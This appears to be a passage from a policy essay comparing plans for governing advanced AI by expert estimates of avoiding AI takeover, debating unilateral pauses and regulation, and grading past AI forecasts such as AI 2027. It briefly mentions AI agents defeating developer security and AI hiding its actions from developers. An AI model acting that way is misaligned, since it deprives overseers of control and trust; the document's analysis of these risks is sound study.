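| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | About 3 years, or 2 if only by cyberattack | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: one laboratory slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. In Plan C, the leading laboratory voluntarily slows down by at least a month. Plan C+ is a variant in which American regulation slows developers by at least two months, without any sabotage of China. Lifland did not score Plan S, the indefinite halt.

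The last column gives the range of answers from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt. For the race, Larsen said 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Their odds for Plan A are a little lower than the 5–20% in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, which also included anything similar.

Avoiding a takeover does not guarantee a great future, because a dictator might control the AI or people might use it badly. Assuming a great future requires avoiding a takeover, Lifland's figures imply that the chance of a great future if a takeover is avoided is 58% under Plan A (42 divided by 72) and 40% under Plan D.

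Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in a race, and 200,000 times as much compute for that work. But the chance of avoiding a takeover rises less than threefold. Lifland evidently thinks that much of the remaining danger comes from problems that more research would not solve, such as officials approving an unsafe system.

The takeoffs under Plans C and D differ by only 0.1 years, or about five weeks, yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover 15 percentage points higher under Plan C. Most of that gain would have to come from using the time better. Five weeks is close to what some people in the industry expect. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated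 its research and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead, or one month.

The writers agree more about Plan A than about Plans C and D. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover run from 70% to 81% for Plan A and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) for Plan D, so even the lowest figure for Plan A is above the highest for Plan D. Greenblatt puts the chance under Plan C at about 80%, which makes Plan A at most about a point better by Greenblatt's estimates. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 30%, so for them the gap is at least about 40 points.

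### Scoring one's own plan

The people who produced these scores also wrote Plan A. AI Futures Project itself observes that everyone wants to claim that their own policies would have great consequences and their rivals' policies terrible ones.

Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and the scores are consistent with that. Lifland gives the group's own plan a 28% chance of ending in a takeover and less than a 50% chance of a great future, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The group also says that Plan S might be better than Plan A and would be harder for well-meaning officials without expertise to bungle.

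However, people who answer candidly can still share the same mistakes. Six people who have spent a year on a plan probably thought it was promising when they began, and they have since discussed the same arguments and used the same models of takeoff. If five of them give similar answers, that is much weaker evidence than similar answers from five people who had never worked together.

They also studied the plans unequally. The day after publication, Larsen wrote on AI Futures Project's blog that nobody had publicly worked through any rival to Plan A in nearly as much depth, so the rivals were more likely to contain hidden difficulties. A rival may look better than it should because nobody has found its problems, or worse because its supporters have had no chance to fix them. The group was able to fix a problem in Plan A by adding a crash programme for verification technology. Larsen would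 like to see a large set of competing scenarios, which would make the comparison fairer.

Lifland's percentages are also conditional forecasts, so part of Plan A's advantage may come from having a careful government. If that explained a third of the 47-point gap between Plans A and D, the plan itself would account for about 31 points.

I would be misleading to treat the figures as measurements.

These estimates are one group's informed opinion. They are reasonable evidence that a working agreement would be safer than a race, but weak evidence of how much safer. A better test would be to have outside forecasters score the plans without knowing who wrote them, ideally after supporters of each plan had described it in equal detail.

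### What ten points of probability are worth

Even rough figures can show what a choice depends on. Suppose a campaign moves ten percentage points of probability from the race to a verified slowdown. On Lifland's estimates, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by

0.10 × (0.72 − 0.25) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

Another option is to make the race safer. The midpoint of the estimated range for Plan D is 37.5%, so making the race 12.5 points safer adds the same amount, about 0.047 (0.375 × 0.125).

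Raising Plan A's chance of adoption by ten points would roughly double it, from 9%, the middle of the range, to 19%. Making the race 12.5 points safer would raise its chance of avoiding a takeover from 25% to 37.5%, almost as high as Plan C's. Both would be large achievements, and the arithmetic does not show which would be easier.

The answer also depends on whose estimates are used. Kokotajlo gives a race a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, so shifting ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding one by at least 6 points. A race would have to become 20 points safer to have the same effect. On Greenblatt's estimates, the shift adds at most 2.6 points, and making a race about 9 points safer would match it. People who think a race is nearly hopeless therefore have good reason to concentrate on an agreement, while those who think it is survivable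 have more reason to prepare for a race.

thezvi records the objection that Plan A turns too few losing worlds into winning ones. At the middle of each adoption range, Plan A contributes about 6.5 points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover, and Plans B to D together contribute about 28.5. By that count, four-fifths of the good outcomes come from futures without an agreement, though the calculation leaves out Plan S and anything else not in the table.

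### Whether to stop alone

In an autumn 2026 essay, Scott Alexander used a similar idea to argue against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want careful companies to stop building more capable AI even if their competitors continue, worried employees to resign, and willing countries to restrict AI without waiting for others.

Alexander still favours a global pause. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lies in what he calls Plan C, by which he means every future without a pause. Those futures would go better if the leading companies employed people who cared about alignment. If all such people resigned and the most careful companies dropped out, less careful companies would build the most powerful AI.

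By Lifland's numbers, this could outweigh the benefit of a successful campaign. A campaign that moved two points of probability from the race to Plan A would add 0.94 points of safety, but it would cancel that gain if it also made the other futures 1.2 points more dangerous. A campaign that moved ten points would do net harm only if it made them over 6.7 points more dangerous. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest against campaigns that are unlikely to move much probability to Plan A.

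*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) supports Alexander on economic grounds. Decker argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

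Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander but calls the need to prepare for both outcomes Alexander's strongest point. He replies that even if most good futures involve no agreement, it doesn't follow that one more person's effort does the most good in those futures. He expects that a reasonable number of resignations and public warnings would help bring about a pause, and would probably also help if no pause came. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else will do it anyway" is not one.

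They also differ over how safe a future without an agreement could be. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at about 25%, and gives a very good version of Plan C+ at least a 90% chance of working. Lifland's 45% is a median over good and bad versions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But if domestic regulation could be made 90% safe, an agreement could add at most ten percentage points. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, found it extremely implausible that one side could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

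*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is more cautious than Alexander about what preparation can achieve. It assumes a lead of one to twelve months and company leaders who lean towards continuing, and it does not expect the available resources to ensure a high degree of safety. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies have no real plan for what follows superintelligence beyond improving their present methods and hoping for the best. Employees who stay to help with Plan C would therefore be relying partly on a plan that most of their employers don't have.

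Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's version of Plan C amounts in practice to racing, because the careful companies also build dangerous AI as fast as they can, on the grounds that they are the good guys. The five-week difference between Lifland's takeoffs gives this some support. Plan C is still a distinct policy if companies use their lead for safety, but outsiders could not tell whether they would until the companies had built the dangerous system.

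### A pause that can end

Much of the dispute concerns a company that stops permanently, but the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a milder version in which a leading company would resume if nobody else paused. The company would announce that it had stopped research on more capable AI, define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.

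Lifland's figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose a company's pause might lead to a worldwide slowdown, which would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from Plan C's 40% to Plan A's 72%. If the company stops permanently and nobody follows, that chance falls to Plan D's 25%, so stopping is worthwhile only if the probability that others follow is above 15/47, or about 32%. If a temporary pause that nobody joins lowers the chance of avoiding a takeover by only two points, a figure assumed for illustration, the threshold is 2/34, or about 6%.

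A company could instead promise to pause only if its competitors do. Irving doubts that such promises are always easier to get, even though they look safer still. To keep one, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Competitors can also wait out a temporary pause if they expect it to end.

### Regulating at home first

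Governments can bind all their own companies at once, which removes part of the problem that a single company faces. Lifland's supplement listed a "domestic-first Plan A", in which rules for American companies come before a deal with China. Hamamoto sees the AI Futures Project's later proposals for American regulation, from August 2026, as a more concrete form of that plan.

The proposals are less developed than Plan A. One would limit which models companies may use to automate AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the use of each generation of AI in building the next.

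On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from the race scenario to domestic regulation raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2 points, while moving them to an international agreement raises it by 4.7. Effort is therefore better spent on domestic regulation if it would shift more than about 2.35 times as much probability as the same effort spent on an agreement. That seems plausible, since domestic regulation needs one government's consent instead of two, but nobody has measured the difference.

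Domestic rules could also lead to an agreement. If half of those ten points later moved on to Plan A, they would add another 1.35 points, for a total of 3.35. But the rules could instead make an agreement less likely, because politicians might decide that the rules had solved the problem, or China might use the time to catch up and lose interest in a deal.

Some people in the industry support going further. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. With coordinated action, their employers would not have to stop alone.

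### The case for an off switch

MIRI, which drafted the treaty for a halt, compared four responses to advanced AI without assigning percentages to them. The first is a halt, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide and then use them. The other three are a US national project to reach superintelligence first, light regulation of companies, and a standoff in which countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. MIRI favours the halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction.

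MIRI separates building an "off switch" from using it. The switch is the ability to monitor AI development, evaluate its dangers and enforce restrictions. MIRI argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want this ability, because it would also help governments deal with terrorism and international instability. This makes the off switch a candidate for a robust policy, unlike a halt, which does badly in the invented table above if safety turns out to be easy.

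Lifland's table omits Plan S, so it is hard to compare MIRI's conclusion with the group's. Much would depend on the state of the world when the halt ended. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Plan S lets chip factories grow slowly. If chips also kept improving for decades and the halt then collapsed, the takeoff would be much faster than the one the halt had prevented. The commenter would cut the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones, so that anyone who broke the deal would need a long time to restart.

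### Planning to change course

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to stay flexible enough to pursue different goals, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks, but they do not choose a plan. The invented scores for light rules, a domestic slowdown and a halt illustrate why flexibility is valuable. If the scenarios are equally likely, the best single policy averages 60. A government that could wait to learn how hard safety was, then choose the best policy for that scenario, would average about 73. If it had only a 50% chance of learning this in time, and otherwise kept light rules, it would still average about 67.

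Some investments are useful whichever scenario occurs. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. In its one-page summary of September 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends similar near-term steps: transparency, more AI specialists in government, tracking of compute, and research on verification. It also recommends enforcing existing export controls, which is more contentious because China may see the controls as hostile. People who disagree about Plans A, C and S can still agree on most of these measures.

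Other policies make sense only under certain assumptions about timing. Strict safety requirements in the near future, for example, are justified only if dangerous AI is expected soon. The RAND review warns that caution also has drawbacks. Rules can favour large companies over new ones or prevent an unknowable number of useful inventions, and a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending.

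Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make officials reconsider. Examples are AI that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Security measures should respond to what unreleased AI can do, and should assume that dangerous AI may come early. Support for workers can respond to observed job losses if governments have already built the programmes.

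One argument against committing in advance to a fixed response when a trigger is met is that nobody can foresee the circumstances. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. That record could also support firmer commitments, since officials who promise only to reconsider can easily do nothing. As a compromise, a government might promise to publish a decision, with reasons, within a month of a trigger being met.

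Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that people this uncertain should prefer plans they can amend. On this view, Plan A's total research transparency is a drawback, because nobody can make published methods secret again. A race also closes off options, since a government cannot return to an earlier plan once superintelligence exists.

Governments may have to choose a plan sooner than expected. Lifland assumed that each plan would start in early 2029, but Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that in November 2026 many people moved their forecasts sharply earlier, after METR published a report on how much AI was accelerating AI research. Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks these revisions went too far, and advises preparing for both upheaval in 2027 and a mostly normal 2029. If Kokotajlo is right, a plan that begins in 2029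 starts too late, and governments would have to rely on whatever monitoring, expertise and emergency powers they could put in place within months.

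## How earlier forecasts and scenarios compare with events

How seriously governments should take a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts by the same people and others have been. Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far are about AI's abilities and the AI business.

### A 2021 essay about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described each year from 2022 to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, language models could not yet hold a conversation, and it took great effort to make one add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. Scott Alexander writes there that someone who didn't notice the essay's date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. *AI 2027*'s website credits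 the essay with predicting models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

Kokotajlo got other things wrong. In the essay, AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The essay also describes AI propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into rival ideological territories, but one of *AI 2027*'s writers, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

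Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so this praise is not independent. Many people also speculated about AI in 2021, and hardly anyone rereads the predictions that turned out wrong. A single success picked out afterwards is weaker evidence of skill than a list of predictions that the forecaster promised in advance to grade.

### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* provides such a list. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. A score of 50% means that events moved half as fast as the scenario predicted. The group scored 15 measurable predictions, averaged them within categories, and then averaged the categories, which gave about 65%. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75%, but seven of them concerned compute, and the group did not want one category to count for nearly half the total.

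The table shows some of the predictions from this exercise and from a second one in August 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
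| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this |
| The leading developer is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026 | Doubtful, because current AI agents can still defeat its security |

The group also judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including its description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable, with few everyday users. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. By that measure, five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of about 83%, which is somewhat more generous than the group's own assessment.

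The lowest score, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. One of the writers said in the discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and researchers later conclude that it rose from 1.05 to 1.2. Uplift grew less than predicted and only reached the level where the scenario began, so measured against the scenario it made no progress.

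*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall score to 70–90% in August. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the AI Futures Project had dropped old predictions from the list, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these, for SWE-bench, had been among the clearest misses. The largest remaining error was about how important the public would consider AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, but the group thinks AI has plainly become more prominent and wonders whether it picked the wrong survey.

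By November the group thought that events were ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on uplift, the measure with the worst score nine months earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put uplift five months ahead of the scenario.

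The evidence behind this is hard to inspect. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR estimates the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from internal data at OpenAI and Google, which show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies and AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks. But the overall score depends on which company is examined, so its value to the nearest ten points should not carry much weight.

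### Dates that moved later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about 18 months that Kokotajlo reported that month.

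| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the move towards later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. The group objected that the newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. In July 2025, Lifland had moved his forecast to a later date, partly because of corrections to the group's model.

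Revisions in both directions are a fairly good sign that a forecaster is responding promptly to evidence. A forecaster who can tell that the next revision will be to an earlier date should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests a slow response. Lifland's median moved earlier at every recorded change between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in all, which looks like such a case. The revisions since then have gone both ways.

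In August 2026 the group used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder, its milestone for AI that takes over coding, would arrive. The methods were based on the length of tasks AI can do, the revenue of AI companies, and how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the third method, Kokotajlo assumed that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone required a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027.

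The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's. The agreement had been a weak reason for confidence because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have been biased towards their existing views.

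The November update's writers all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AGI by the definition above arrives before 2028. Lifland and colleagues offer several possible explanations for their model's failure but reach no firm conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can replace human researchers arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that many people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

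### Panels that expected too little

Forecasting panels have made the opposite mistake from *AI 2027* by underestimating AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament, it found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. On one of these questions, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

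Experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The Institute found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Four AI questions are also too few to support firm conclusions, especially since one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain most of the errors.

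*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published by the writer Benjamin Todd in October 2026, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well to expect what leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but models had scored about three times that by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

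Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Participants in an AI Digest survey expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Benchmark results can therefore provide some evidence about whose dates for human-level AI are better, though benchmarks test only a small part of what such an AI would have to do.

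Between April 2025 and August 2026, AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* described but faster than most forecasters expected. Officials who had relied on superforecasters alone would have been less prepared than those who had also planned for the *AI 2027* scenario. This is a success for fast-progress scenarios, but the comparison covers only one technology over less than a year and a half.

### From better AI to catastrophe

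Forecasters can check their predictions about AI's abilities every few months, when companies release new models, but they get no similar practice at predicting treaties between rival powers or loss of control of AI. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right but asks where the predicted growth and job losses are. Those effects could still come later, but being right about AI's abilities does not make a forecaster right about their consequences.

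In an example with invented numbers, two forecasters each give fast progress an 80% chance and think a takeover is possible only if progress is fast. One puts the chance of a takeover in that case at 70%, the other at 5%, so their overall estimates are 56% and 4%. When fast progress arrives, the estimates rise to 70% and 5%. Because both gave fast progress the same chance, its arrival is no evidence of which forecaster is right about the danger.

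Some predictions about politics and security deserve more attention than they get. *AI 2027*'s race ending depends on a Chinese rival that is close behind and devoting national resources to catching up. *AI 2027* was nearly right about the size of the gap, but China had not consolidated its AI projects on the scenario's schedule. That error is more relevant to the case for expecting a race than OpenAI's revenue is, although China could still consolidate its projects in 2027.

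Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* also predicted an intelligence explosion, and its record is similarly incomplete. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight claims as on track and one as wrong. The prediction that the US government would launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 was still open, and it was too early to judge the claims about an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage from superintelligence.

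Forecasts of the outcomes that matter most may never get a usable score. If humanity went extinct, nobody could grade the forecasts, and survival would not refute a forecast that gave extinction a 25% chance. Forecasters can be tested on earlier steps, such as whether spies steal a leading model, whether AI hides what it is doing from its developers, and whether officials stop a project after a warning. Accurate forecasts of these steps would be better evidence about a scenario's later events than accurate forecasts of benchmark scores.

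### Warnings that people heed

A forecast of disaster can look wrong because people heeded it and prevented the disaster. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired many computer systems that stored years as two digits. Few failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

Suppose an analyst warns of 100 different dangers and correctly gives each a 40% chance of ending in disaster if nobody acts. Governments act on half of the warnings and cut the risk in those cases to 10%. On average, disasters will occur in 20 of the 50 cases where governments ignored the warning and in 5 of the 50 where they acted. A critic who counts 25 disasters in 100 cases will think the analyst exaggerated, even though 40% was the correct risk without action.

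Counting only the ignored warnings would work for the critic here, but only because all the dangers were equal. Governments are more likely to act on the most serious dangers, so the ignored warnings would mostly be about milder ones, and the analyst would again look too pessimistic. With AI there is also only one case, so nobody can compare what happens when people heed the warnings with what happens when they ignore them.

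Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when AI milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, but the group had not thought much about this, and some of the writers had explicitly assumed there would be none. The new rule makes the forecasts clearer and means that a slowdown would not count against them. But if one happened, nobody could tell whether the dates had been right, and the group is itself seeking a slowdown by urging companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. To keep the rule from becoming an excuse, the group would have to say beforehand how large a slowdown would void a forecast.

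### Scoring scenarios without probabilities

Counting hits does not work well when predictions include no probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate could reflect great skill at hard questions or poor judgement on easy ones. Scenario sets are even harder to score because their makers don't expect every scenario to come true.

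One way to test a set of scenarios is to check whether events fall within its range. The British government's 2023 scenarios for 2030 already do badly at the low end. In the slowest, AI Disappoints, the best systems in 2030 have only just moved beyond those released in 2024. Developers had gone well past that level by mid-2026, and officials raised the bottom of the range above it in their 2026 revision. A department that treated the old slow scenario as its cautious case would have prepared for too little progress.

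A team could pass this test by making its range so wide that nothing falls outside. A fairer score adds a penalty for width:

score = width of the range + k × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better, and k sets how heavily a surprise is penalised relative to a vague range. Suppose one team expects AI's capability in 2030 to be between 1 and 9 on some scale, another expects between 4 and 7, and the outcome is 8. The first team scores 8, the width of its range. The second scores 3 + k, the width of its range plus a penalty for missing the outcome. The narrow range therefore scores better if k is below 5 and worse if k is above 5. For dangers such as loss of control, where a surprise could be fatal, k should probably be high, which favours wide ranges.

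Events can also fall within the range on every factor and still resemble none of the scenarios. Suppose the world in 2030 scored 5 for capability, 2 for distribution, 3 for security, 4 for adoption, 4 for job displacement and 4 for global cooperation on the British scales. Each score is within the range of the 2026 set. The closest scenario by total difference in scores is Take-Off, which is six points away. Three of those points come from cooperation, which is 1 in Take-Off. Officials who had prepared for Take-Off would have expected an arms race, but governments would be working together.

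Revising scenarios makes them harder to score. The 2026 changes may well improve the British scenarios, but anyone who grades them in 2030 should grade both versions so that the earlier mistakes stay on record. They should also allow for Britain's policy response in the meantime, which the scenarios leave out.

The Government Office for Science intended its 2023 scenarios to improve decisions rather than to predict, so accuracy is only one test of them. The office could also ask departments which plans they changed because of the scenarios, and whether they would have regretted not changing them.
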